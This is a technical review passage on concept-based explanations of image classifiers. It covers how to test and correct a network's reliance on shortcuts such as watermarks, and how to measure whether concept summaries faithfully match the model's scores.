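An audit can also provide some evidence that a model does not rely on irrelevant concepts. Rane and colleagues examined a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its predictions to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together. The linear readout ranked employment status second, after age, and sex third, which would be worrying if the network used them.

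They checked the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, in two ways. For six concepts, they compared the network's error on a normal group with its error on a group in which the concept no longer correlated with age. The differences were at most 0.07 years, and none was significant. They could not run this check for employment status because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

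The other check tested whether the prediction still varied with a concept after accounting for age and the remaining seven concepts. It varied significantly with scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency, the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age, although each had a share of 0.4% or less. Systolic blood pressure, which ICON ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold (0.0065 against 0.0063), which slightly weakens the match. Neither check supported the reliance on employment and sex that the readout had suggested.

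#### Limits

ICON can only assess concepts that someone has annotated. If a network relies on a scanner setting that isn't among them, the share of variation left unexplained may be large, but it doesn't identify the setting. The share can also be large when no concept is missing, because ICON assumes that the network represents concepts linearly and so counts the nonlinear part of an annotated concept as unexplained. In the skin-cancer networks, about 80% or more of the variation was unexplained in every hidden layer, so a high figure there is little evidence that a concept is missing.

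Rane and colleagues recommend including every available annotation and considering several layers together. They also advise following up each concept ICON singles out with a targeted test, because ICON observes the network without changing any concept to see the effect.

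## Confirming reliance by changing the representation, and correcting it

A concept can have a large contribution and a high ICON share even though the classifier would give the same answers without it. To confirm reliance, one has to change the concept and see whether the output changes. Four tests do this, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Remove the concept from the activations, or add it, and run the rest of the network.
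2. Repeat the edit along random directions of the same length. If these have the same effect, the concept doesn't explain the result.
3. Edit the image itself, for example by erasing a watermark or stamping it onto other pictures.
4. Measure accuracy on images where the concept and the label no longer go together.

The first two tests are not enough, because a direction may not represent the concept it is named after. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes concept vectors trained without any examples of the target concept. They classified the concept only slightly worse than ordinary vectors did, and an ordinary vector for *car* seemed to respond to vegetation and road. An edit along that vector might therefore change a prediction because of the road. Changing only the car in the image would show whether the prediction depends on the car.

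The fourth test shows whether the reliance reduces accuracy. The sex-balanced sample in the binge-drinking study served a similar purpose, though with a retrained network.

### Setting a concept to a chosen level

To edit a patch embedding x, Doumanoglou and colleagues read the concept with the filter w and write the change along the encoding direction s:

x′ = x + (t − w · x) s.

Here t is the concept's target level. If w · s = 1, the new embedding has exactly that level. To remove a concept, one can set t to the concept's average level in patches that don't contain it, or to a very low level found in real patches.

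In the earlier example, x = (5, 3) contains two units of the concept and three of the distractor. Setting t to 0 gives (3, 3), which leaves only the three units of distractor. A step along the filter instead would have changed the distractor as well. For the random control, we would move x the same distance, 2, in a random direction.

### The chess-piece experiment

Doumanoglou and colleagues tried the whole sequence on a small network with a planted shortcut. They used 210 pictures of bishops, knights and rooks from online chess, and stamped the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook training images. The network had five convolutional layers and 16-entry patch embeddings.

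The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly. When the researchers stamped the watermark on all of them, accuracy fell to 34% because the network classified every piece as a rook. This experiment serves as both the third and fourth tests, and it leaves little doubt that the network relies on the watermark.

They then learned six direction pairs from the training images without labels. One detector marked the watermark with an IoU of 0.85, far above the 0.04 usually required to name a detector. Its encoding direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the pattern-based vector, which they computed from the watermark's known positions. The RCAV score was +1 for *rook* and −1 for the other two classes.

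To correct the network without retraining it, they replaced each patch embedding in the last convolutional layer with

x′ = ReLU(x − m k ŝ), where m = σ(w · x − b).

- ŝ is the learned encoding direction of the watermark.
- k is the amount of watermark to subtract. It equals w · x − t, where t is the average decoded value over patches in which the detector finds no watermark.
- m is a gate between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the detector is confident that the watermark is present, 0.5 at the threshold b, and close to 0 if the detector is confident that it is absent.
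- ReLU keeps the result non-negative, like everything else the final layer receives.

The gate usually makes the removal partial. With x = (5, 3), a threshold of 1 and t = 0.2, k is 1.8 and m is 0.73, so the formula subtracts 1.32 and leaves 0.68 units of the concept instead of 0.2. A patch with no watermark would change by only about 0.05.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
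| Clean, all | 93% | 92% |
| Clean bishops | 95% | 95% |
| Clean knights | 95% | 100% |
| Clean rooks | 92% | 82% |
| Watermarked, all | 34% | 65% |
| Watermarked bishops | 0% | 50% |
| Watermarked knights | 0% | 72% |
| Watermarked rooks | 100% | 73% |

The correction recovered 31 of the 59 percentage points of accuracy lost to the watermark. The network still classified 30% of the watermarked bishops as rooks. On clean images, accuracy on rooks fell by ten points, which a gain on knights partly offset in the overall figure. The test set has only about 63 pictures, roughly 20 of each piece, so ten points is about two pictures.

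As a control, the researchers replaced ŝ in the formula with ten random directions, keeping k the same. Nine of the random directions changed nothing, and neither did the decoding direction. The tenth raised accuracy on watermarked images by 15 points, half as much as ŝ did. In 16 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with any given direction, so one in ten may well overlap with the watermark by chance. Ten draws are also too few for a strict test, because if ŝ were no better than the random directions, it would still rank first out of eleven about 9% of the time.

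The experiment shows that the method can work from start to finish, but it gives little evidence about large networks. A person can look through the crops for six directions in a few minutes, and these researchers knew what they were looking for. They also report that the watermark appeared when they used six directions, but an analyst who didn't know the shortcut couldn't choose the number that way. The watermark was also the same word in the same corner every time.

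The gate is probably the most serious obstacle. It opens only where the detector fires, and the average detector in the 512-direction ResNet18 set found 20% of the patches that contained its concept, so with a detector like that the formula would leave most of the shortcut in place.

### Replacing a road and a building

Doumanoglou and colleagues also edited the representation of a photograph that the ResNet18 scene classifier labelled *driveway* with 69% confidence. They made two replacements, each time removing one concept from the patches and then adding another.

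| Replacement | After removal | After addition |
|---|---|---|
| Road by building | *driveway*, 30.5% | *apartment building*, 22% |
| Building by airplane | *driveway*, 70.4% | *runway*, 57% |

Reporting the two steps separately shows the effect of each. Removing the road more than halved the confidence in *driveway*, so the road supported that prediction. Removing the building had little effect, so the change to *runway* came from adding the airplane. Both final predictions are what a person would expect, although the network's confidence in the apartment building was only 22%.

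The edits were extreme, however. The target levels came from the top or bottom 0.005% of patches in the Broden dataset, or one patch in 20,000. The second edit therefore shows how the network responds to an exceptionally strong airplane signal, and an ordinary one might not have changed the answer. The experiment also used only one photograph and included no comparison with random directions.

### When removing one feature changes nothing

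*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a much less clear-cut result. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt network to distinguish 70 aircraft families, which it did with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last grid of patch embeddings. He picked eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

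For each feature, he took the 50 patches that activated it most. He blurred each patch in the image, alone or with its neighbours, and separately set the feature to zero in the activations, at that patch's position or at all 49. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's logit and the share of predictions that changed.

| Change | Logit drop: selected / random | Predictions changed: selected / random |
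|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 / 0.080 | 1.5% / 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block | 4.503 / 1.074 | 22% / 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 / 0.000 | 0% / 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 / 0.000 | 0% / 0% |

The regions clearly matter, but removing the feature everywhere lowered the logit only about 2% as much as blurring the block did. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several features and positions. That seems right, since blurring a block destroys everything in it, including what the other features represent. A reader who saw only the blurring results might have credited the whole effect to the one feature under study.

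The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that the network ignores these features. Lowering the logit by 4.5 changed only 22% of predictions, so this network usually has a wide margin, and a concept that changes the logit by a full point would rarely change a prediction. It is better to report the change in the logit as well, which shows that the network relies slightly on these features.

Both controls could be stricter. A random patch may show mostly sky, so the blurring comparison partly tests whether the aircraft matters more than the background. A random SAE feature is probably inactive in most images, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Chen and colleagues, who removed spurious concepts from a bird classifier, chose their random concepts from the highly active ones, which makes the comparison fairer and would suit most studies of this kind.

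Changing several related concepts together can have a larger effect. In *Concept-SAE* (2025), a network labelled some photographs of men as female, with weak activations for *beard*, *mustache* and *Adam's apple*. Raising these activations changed the prediction to male. This confirms that the concepts influence the output, but it isn't a way to correct the model, because choosing which activations to raise requires knowing the right answer.

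The chess and driveway edits may have worked better than Sharma's because the chess network had one direction for the whole watermark and the driveway edits pushed concepts to levels that almost never occur. Sharma removed one of 8,192 features at its natural strength, which is closer to what an analyst of a real classifier would face.

### Three places to correct a model

Once the tests confirm an unwanted reliance, one can edit the activations, penalise the direction during training, or change the balance of the data.

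**Editing the activations.** The best-known method is P-ClArC, short for projective class artifact compensation. It inserts a step that gives every embedding the same value along the concept direction:

x′ = x − (s · x) s + (s · z) s,

where s has length 1 and z is the average embedding of images without the concept. Unlike the chess formula, it has no gate and no separate filter.

Using one direction for both reading and writing can distort the embeddings of clean images. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the average clean embedding is (3, 3). A patch with two units of concept and one of distractor is (3, 1), and a clean patch with one unit of distractor is (1, 1). P-ClArC turns both into (3, 1). The classifier can no longer distinguish them by the concept, which is the aim, but the clean patch now looks as if it contained two units of the concept. Delzer and Bender point out that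 clean images are safe only if the concept is roughly at right angles to everything the task needs. In many cases the later layers need some retraining.

They also note that the projection applies to every class. Water jets, for example, are a shortcut for *fireboat* but good evidence for *fountain*, and P-ClArC would remove them for both.

**Penalising the direction.** RR-ClArC ("right reason") retrains the network with an extra term in the loss:

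loss = ordinary loss + λ (∇z · s)².

Here z is a weighted sum of the logits, ∇z · s is the slope along the concept direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the last layer, the slope for a single class is v · s, so training pushes the concept's coefficient for that class towards zero. The weights in z can be zero for some classes, so one could correct *fireboat* without penalising *fountain*.

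Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut first, a limitation that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) stresses for methods that penalise or erase a concept. They also require an accurate direction, because if it includes part of a relevant concept, the correction suppresses that part too.

**Rebalancing the data.** Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. A group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high loss.

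Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images. A generative model alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed. If the generator only made the watermark bolder and the classifier switched to *smiling*, the teacher judges that the person still isn't smiling. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but someone has to judge every altered picture, which means 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images with four alterations each.

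### Which corrections work

Delzer and Bender compared all five methods on the classifiers they had used to test SpRAy. In eight of the nine cases, the smallest groups had only eight training images. In the ninth, the task is to classify ovarian follicles by maturity, and size is a natural shortcut because mature follicles tend to be larger. Delzer and Bender tested every group separately, since overall accuracy on biased data can be high even when the network fails completely on rare groups.

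| Method | Average over groups, nine cases | Worst group, nine cases | Average over groups, follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best overall, and penalising the direction worked better than projecting it out, but no method was best in every case. On one set of tissue images, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while P-ClArC raised both. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO improved average accuracy in all nine cases.

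The comparison's setup somewhat favours CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a practitioner wouldn't have, although an expert could replace that network. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. DFR had as few as 32 images for retraining, all of which the classifier had already seen. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came close to CFKD.

The first four corrections used the true group labels. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy instead, they could run only five of the nine cases, and the results were mostly worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network, so a correction based on poor labels can do more harm than the shortcut itself. The choice of settings also depended partly on luck, because most validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups.

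Results on larger pretrained models are also evidence against removing a single direction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares projection with training on counterfactual images, for a linear classifier on top of a general-purpose vision model. On the paper's measure of improvement, projection scored 53.4 and counterfactual training scored 84.7 on artificial images of squares. On recognising blond hair, the scores were 22.6 and 70.6. The paper attributes this to large models storing a concept along several redundant directions, so the information survives the removal of one. Training on counterfactual images makes the classifier ignore the concept wherever it is stored.

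Removing a group of concepts is more promising. Chen and colleagues worked with a linear classifier on CLIP that relies on the background to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Removing the concepts their circuits identified as spurious gave higher accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, the hardest group, than any other method they compared. One of the other methods required people to choose the land concepts, such as "bamboo" and "forest", by hand.

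Rebalancing can also start from concepts. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) used a bank of 224 concepts, each with 200 generated pictures. The method finds concepts whose influence on a class varies between clusters of the training data. If *bed* is an unstable cue for *cat*, it blends pictures of beds into the pictures of dogs. On a set of cats and dogs in different surroundings, accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.1% to 73.5%, compared with 66.0% for Group DRO. On the waterbirds, Group DRO was slightly better (90.6% against 88.7%).

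Their largest lead over the best competing method was 9.6 points, on skin lesions with several artifacts at once. The area under the ROC curve there was 55.1%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best correction only raised the classifier from below chance to slightly above it.

A corrected model may also replace one shortcut with another. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studied classifiers that first score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. One classifier relied on *bookcase*, a sign that a picture was taken indoors. After the researchers removed that concept and retrained the model in the ordinary way, it relied on *bedroom*, an equally good sign of that. Their own retraining method, CBDebug, left no strong indoor cue among the top five concepts. Both retrained models would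 have passed a test for bookcases alone, so the retest after a correction should vary the whole setting independently of the class, with pictures of each class both indoors and outdoors.

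## Testing whether a summary matches the model

Corrections like these start from a summary, and if the summary is wrong, an analyst may correct something harmless and leave the real shortcut in place. Changing one concept and recording the output tests only that concept. It doesn't show whether the listed concepts and their importances together account for the network's scores.

### Predicting the scores from the explanation

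Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this question into a test. Suppose someone sees only the explanation of an image: how much of each concept it contains, and how important each concept is for each class. A fixed rule, called the surrogate, combines these numbers into a score for every class. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the surrogate's scores match the network's:

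error = average over images of d(f(x), g(E(x))).

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, E(x) is the explanation, g is the surrogate, and d measures the difference between the two outputs. A completely faithful explanation has zero error on every image.

For example, suppose an explanation assigns a police-van photograph two units of wheel and one of lettering, with importances of 1.5 and 3 respectively. Its estimate of the logit is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 6. If the network's logit is 7.5, the estimate is 1.5 too low.

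The result also depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate is a simple sum, a person could work it out by hand, at least in principle. If it is itself a neural network, a close match may come from what that network has learned, and the explanation alone may tell a reader very little.

### What the concepts leave out

The missing 1.5 is the unexplained remainder. Completeness is the share that the concepts do explain, here 6/7.5 = 80%.

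Even when the concepts explain most of a logit, the remainder can decide the prediction. Suppose a photograph has a *police van* logit of 7.5, of which the concepts explain 6, and an *ambulance* logit of 6.5, of which they explain 6.2. The network chooses *police van*, but the concepts alone favour *ambulance*. Whatever determined the network's choice is missing from the explanation, and it could be a watermark.

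Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, make the remainder explicit. Their method splits the pooled embedding into one part per concept and a last part, x⊥, at right angles to all the concepts. Multiplying each part by the class vector v gives

v · x = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + v · x⊥,

where rᵢ is the contribution of concept i. Apart from the constant that the final layer adds, the sum always equals the logit. This equality is no evidence that the concepts are good, because with useless concepts the last term would simply absorb almost everything. The informative number is the size of that term.

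In an example from *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues), the concepts reached a completeness of 0.66, and the most important one contributed 0.17. The remaining 0.34 was therefore twice that concept's contribution, but a bar chart of the concepts alone would have left it out.

Completeness can also refer to accuracy. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method, measures how much of the original network's accuracy above guessing remains when a small trained network receives only the concept scores as input. This measure is more lenient because the predicted class can stay the same even if every class score changes.

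### Why deletion scores mislead

Most papers on concept importance instead delete concepts in order of importance and measure how quickly the logit or the accuracy falls. They treat a steep fall as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every method used its own version of this test. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in from their surroundings, and CRAFT sets the concept factor to zero.

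One objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. With the wheel and asphalt directions from the NMF example, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the patch (4, 1, 3) contains two units of wheel and one of asphalt. A common way to delete the wheel is to subtract the patch's projection onto the wheel direction. Because the two directions partly overlap, this subtracts 2.2 units of wheel instead of 2. It leaves (−0.4, 1, 0.8), when the correct result is asphalt alone, (0, 1, 1).

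The example also illustrates their second objection. A layer that ends in ReLU never produces −0.4, so the rest of the network receives an embedding unlike any it has processed. Its response may give little evidence of how it treats real images. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploited this gap by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which hid the model's reliance on undesirable features in realistic ones.

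The objection that deleting a concept can produce unrealistic results is much stronger for painted-over pixels and earlier layers than for the last layer. At the last layer, subtracting a given vector changes the logit by the same amount whether or not the result is realistic.

A deletion curve also depends only on the order of the concepts. An explanation that gives two concepts importances of 3 and 2 gets the same curve as one that gives them 3 and 0.01, although at most one of them can have the sizes right. Deletion is a poor way to grade a whole explanation, but deleting or adjusting a single concept is still a reasonable way to test whether the classifier relies on it, especially if the concept is set to a level found in real patches.

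### How SURF works

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), compares the scores directly. The surrogate must be as simple as possible and use every part of the explanation, including the importances. SURF also counts errors on all classes, not just the predicted one.

The surrogate copies the form of the network's final layer. Leaving out the constant, the logit of class c is

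v_c · x = ‖v_c‖ × (v_c/‖v_c‖ · x),

where ‖v_c‖ is the length of the class vector. The network can therefore serve as its own explanation, with one concept per class: the direction is v_c/‖v_c‖ and the importance is ‖v_c‖. SURF allows K concepts per class and adds up their effects:

ŷ_c = a_c1 u_c1 + a_c2 u_c2 + … + a_cK u_cK.

Here u_ck is the factor of the class's k-th concept in the image, and a_ck is its importance. Nothing in the formula needs training.

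SURF then calculates two errors over N images and C classes:

logit error = (1/(N·C)) Σₙ Σ_c |y_nc − ŷ_nc|

probability error = (1/(2N)) Σₙ Σ_c |p_nc − p̂_nc|

The y values are logits and the p values are probabilities after the softmax. Hats mark the surrogate's values. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to correct the surrogate, so it runs from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both the logit error and the probability error because each has weaknesses. The logit error is hard to compare between networks because the scale of the logits varies, and averaging over 101 classes dilutes a large error on the class that matters. The probability error is comparable between networks, but it can be small even when the logits of unlikely classes are far off.

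### Randomizing the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on three explanations whose correct ranking they knew. The first was the network's own final layer, which is perfectly faithful by definition. The second kept that layer's directions but used random importances, and the third used random directions and random importances. A sound measure should rate each explanation as less faithful than the one before.

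The table compares SURF with two older surrogates. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the embedding from the concept factors and feeds it to the classifier's own final layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate uses a trained network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. Each cell shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the classifier's, followed by the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

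| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 | 3.3% / 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% / 0.865 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.6% / 0.125 |
| SURF | 100% / 0.000 | 97.5% / 0.862 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ICE's measure does not use the importances, so it gives a perfect score even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure rates the fully random explanation best, evidently because a trained surrogate can predict the right class even from meaningless projections. It is unclear why the measure fails on the perfect explanation. Only SURF ranks the three explanations in the right order.

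The middle column also shows that top-class agreement is a weak test. With random importances, the surrogate still picks the right class 97.5% of the time, presumably because that class's logit is so much larger than the others that rescaling rarely changes which is largest.

### Seven methods on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods. The main test used a ResNet50 that they had retrained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. Its accuracy was 95.6%. Every method except the SAE found five concepts per class. The SAE learned one shared set of 505 directions, the same total, with five active at a time. CDISCO is based on SVD, and HU-MCD is Grobrügge and colleagues' version of MCD. Rank correlation compares the surrogate's ordering of the classes with the network's.

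| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |

ICE matches the network's top class for 98.9% of images, but on average it puts 63% of its probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT matches the top class for 90.6% of images, and its probability error is about as large as that of a random explanation.

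Suppose, for example, that the network's logits for *police van*, *ambulance* and *fire engine* are 6, 2 and 0, and the surrogate's are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both rank *police van* first, but the network gives it a probability of 98% and the surrogate gives it 43%, with 26% for *ambulance* and 32% for *fire engine*. The probability error is 0.55. Someone who relied on this explanation would correctly predict the network's top class but misjudge how close the decision was and which class came second.

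Part of the failure comes from mismatched units. In this benchmark, ICE's importances were TCAV scores and CRAFT's were Sobol indices. Neither is on the scale of a logit, so multiplying them by concept factors can't be expected to reproduce the logit. Kumar and Ahuja gave MCD the exact coefficients, the class vector times each concept direction. Doing the same for ICE and CRAFT would show how much of the gap is due to their directions. Scale doesn't explain the whole failure, because the rank correlations were also low, and multiplying all the scores by one constant wouldn't improve them.

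Another cause, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, while SURF needs a score for every class on every image. To calculate the *piano* score for a photograph of a camera, a method has to describe the camera using concepts learned from pianos. ICE and CRAFT were not meant for this. Their results show that we can't expect explanations learned separately for each class to reproduce the network's choice between classes, but these methods may still explain pianos well on pictures of pianos.

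The results on other networks were more mixed. On VGG11, the SAE's surrogate matched the network's top class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE, although the SAE's probability error was slightly lower (0.567 against 0.616). On InceptionV3, ICE's agreement fell to 50.3%. Only two of the methods could run on a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, and the SAE was the better of them. Its surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, which is a lot given that the network's own error is 5.14 years.

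Using more concepts doesn't reliably make a summary match the model better. As the number of concepts per class grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains levelled off, which suggests a natural point to stop adding concepts.

SURF covers only the final layer, because only there is the logit a weighted sum. Suppose an earlier layer contains concepts A and B, and a later layer responds only when both are present. No pair of fixed importances can reproduce that response, so SURF would show an error even if the concepts and their factors were exactly right. Kumar and Ahuja leave the extension to earlier layers for future work, so the measure can't yet assess summaries such as the many-layer concept graphs described above.

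### Bringing explanations closer to the network

MCD is meant to capture more of the network by letting each concept occupy a subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction, which can represent only how strong a concept is. Embeddings of a wheel seen from the side and one seen from the front can then count as the same concept without lying along the same line. MCD groups embeddings that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group, then uses PCA within each group to find the directions that span it.

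This probably explains much of MCD's lead over ICE in the benchmark, where MCD's probability error was 0.426 and ICE's was 0.628. The comparison isn't quite equal, because five subspaces contain more numbers than five directions, and a reader has to understand all the variation within each subspace. Kumar and Ahuja also set MCD's remainder to zero because a reader can't interpret it. Including it would have made the logits match the model's exactly.

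HU-MCD learns its concepts from segmented objects and parts instead of grid positions. Grobrügge and colleagues report that it beat MCD and ACE on the deletion test. Its lead over MCD was smaller on the reverse test, which reveals concepts one by one in a hidden image. According to SURF, however, HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both use few concepts but less faithful when they use many.

*FACE* keeps single directions and changes how NMF learns them. It minimises

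½ ‖A − UV‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q),

where p holds the network's class probabilities for the original activations A, q holds those for the reconstruction UV, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. The first term alone isn't enough, because the final layer can turn a small reconstruction error into a large change in the prediction. In one test, the researchers took only images that a ResNet34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy on the class *train* fell to 40%. FACE kept it at 100% for every class tested.

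| Divergence from the original predictions | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

The improvement ranges from slight to fivefold. By Pinsker's inequality, the average probability error is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence. This limit is 0.33 for a divergence of 0.220, which is a loose guarantee, and 0.10 for a divergence of 0.021. These errors come from feeding the reconstruction to the network's own final layer, so they aren't comparable with SURF's and don't test the concept importances, which FACE estimates with Sobol indices.

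The new term can change what a reader learns. For the class *gray hair*, CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. If FACE is right, the classifier may be using signs of age as a shortcut. However, the evidence that FACE ranks concepts better consists of deletion and insertion scores, so this example gives a reason to investigate the shortcut but doesn't establish that it exists.

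*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) builds the explanation into the classifier. It inserts an SAE between two layers and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect the prediction. The later layers use an operation called B-cos, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix, without adding constants, and scales each output down according to how poorly its weights align with the input. For any one image, a stack of these layers is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer.

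Adding the SAE to the B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their FaCT contribution, the top logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices or plain gradients. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did better when the researchers protected those concepts from deletion.

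FaCT's sums are exact, but the matrix used to compute them changes with the image. A contribution of 2 for wheels doesn't mean that removing the wheels would lower the logit by 2, because the other contributions would change too. FaCT also explains only classifiers built for the purpose, so a hospital that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to get these explanations.

### Planting a shortcut of known strength

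Another way to test an explanation is to train networks whose behaviour is known in advance. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a block of solid colour to a share of the training images, using a different colour for each class. They trained 11 classifiers, raising the share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Classifiers trained with a larger share lost more accuracy on images without the block, so they evidently relied more on the block and less on the real content.

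The researchers then scored ordinary concepts, 26 for celebrity faces (CelebA) and 103 for everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff), and averaged the sizes of the scores. The average should fall as the classifier comes to depend on the block. A correlation of 1 would mean the average tracked the change perfectly.

| Method | Everyday scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck, three versions | −0.63 to −0.28 | −0.84 to 0.71 |
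| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant, which is expected because its score ignores the size of an effect. The bottleneck methods, which train a simpler model to imitate the classifier through concepts, gave inconsistent results.

Hide and Seek, the researchers' own method, uses an image-and-text model to find 50 pictures of a concept, covers the patches where the concept appears, and records the drop in the class probability. It therefore has the usual problems of deleting pixels. In the paper's main comparison, it agreed best with the reference scores, but those scores also came from covering parts of images. This gave Hide and Seek an advantage, so the researchers added the shortcut test.

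The block wasn't among the concepts the methods scored, so none of them had to find it. The test shows whether the importance of real concepts falls when it should, but not whether an analyst would discover the shortcut. ICON's test with planted microscope borders checked this more directly, because the border was on its list of concepts.

### Repeating the analysis

A summary can match the network's scores and still depend on chance. NMF and SAEs often start from random values, so a second run may end with different directions that fit about equally well.

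The FACE experiments give an idea of how much results can vary between runs. Over five runs with ResNet34 on the face images, CRAFT's divergence averaged 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.066, so a single run could easily have been half or one and a half times the average. FACE's standard deviation was only 0.001. These figures measure how well the predictions were preserved, and the concepts themselves could vary more or less.

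In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good score shows that an SAE has learned anything real. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were active much more often than others, as in real data, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

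The SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent directions. This makes them poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because they would miss a concept like a watermark that appears in 2% of the images. The test was demanding, with 32 times as many directions as dimensions. Many vision SAEs use smaller dictionaries, which may make the problem easier.

The second experiment used real activations, mainly from language models. It compared normally trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was fixed at random values, or whose decoder directions could move only a little from a random start. These baselines came close to the trained SAEs on an automatic interpretability score (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying known properties from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They scored about the same on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

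Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that these scores can't show that the trained SAEs learned anything. The SAEs may still have learned something. The results may not carry over fully to vision networks, but the comparison is easy enough that a vision study has little reason to omit it.

Archetypal SAEs are designed to make the directions more stable. Each direction is built from a weighted average of real embeddings, much as in Convex NMF, which reduces the effect of the random start. One of the scores proposed with them measures each direction's similarity to the closest class vector. Kumar and Ahuja object that this score uses only the best match and doesn't translate into an error in the output. A method that returned the same list for every network would also be perfectly stable, so a summary has to be faithful as well as stable.

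Results also vary with the choice of images and candidate concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed how much the annotated dataset matters, and *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to missing error bars. If a concept rarely appears in the images, nobody can estimate its importance with confidence, but most methods still return a single number.

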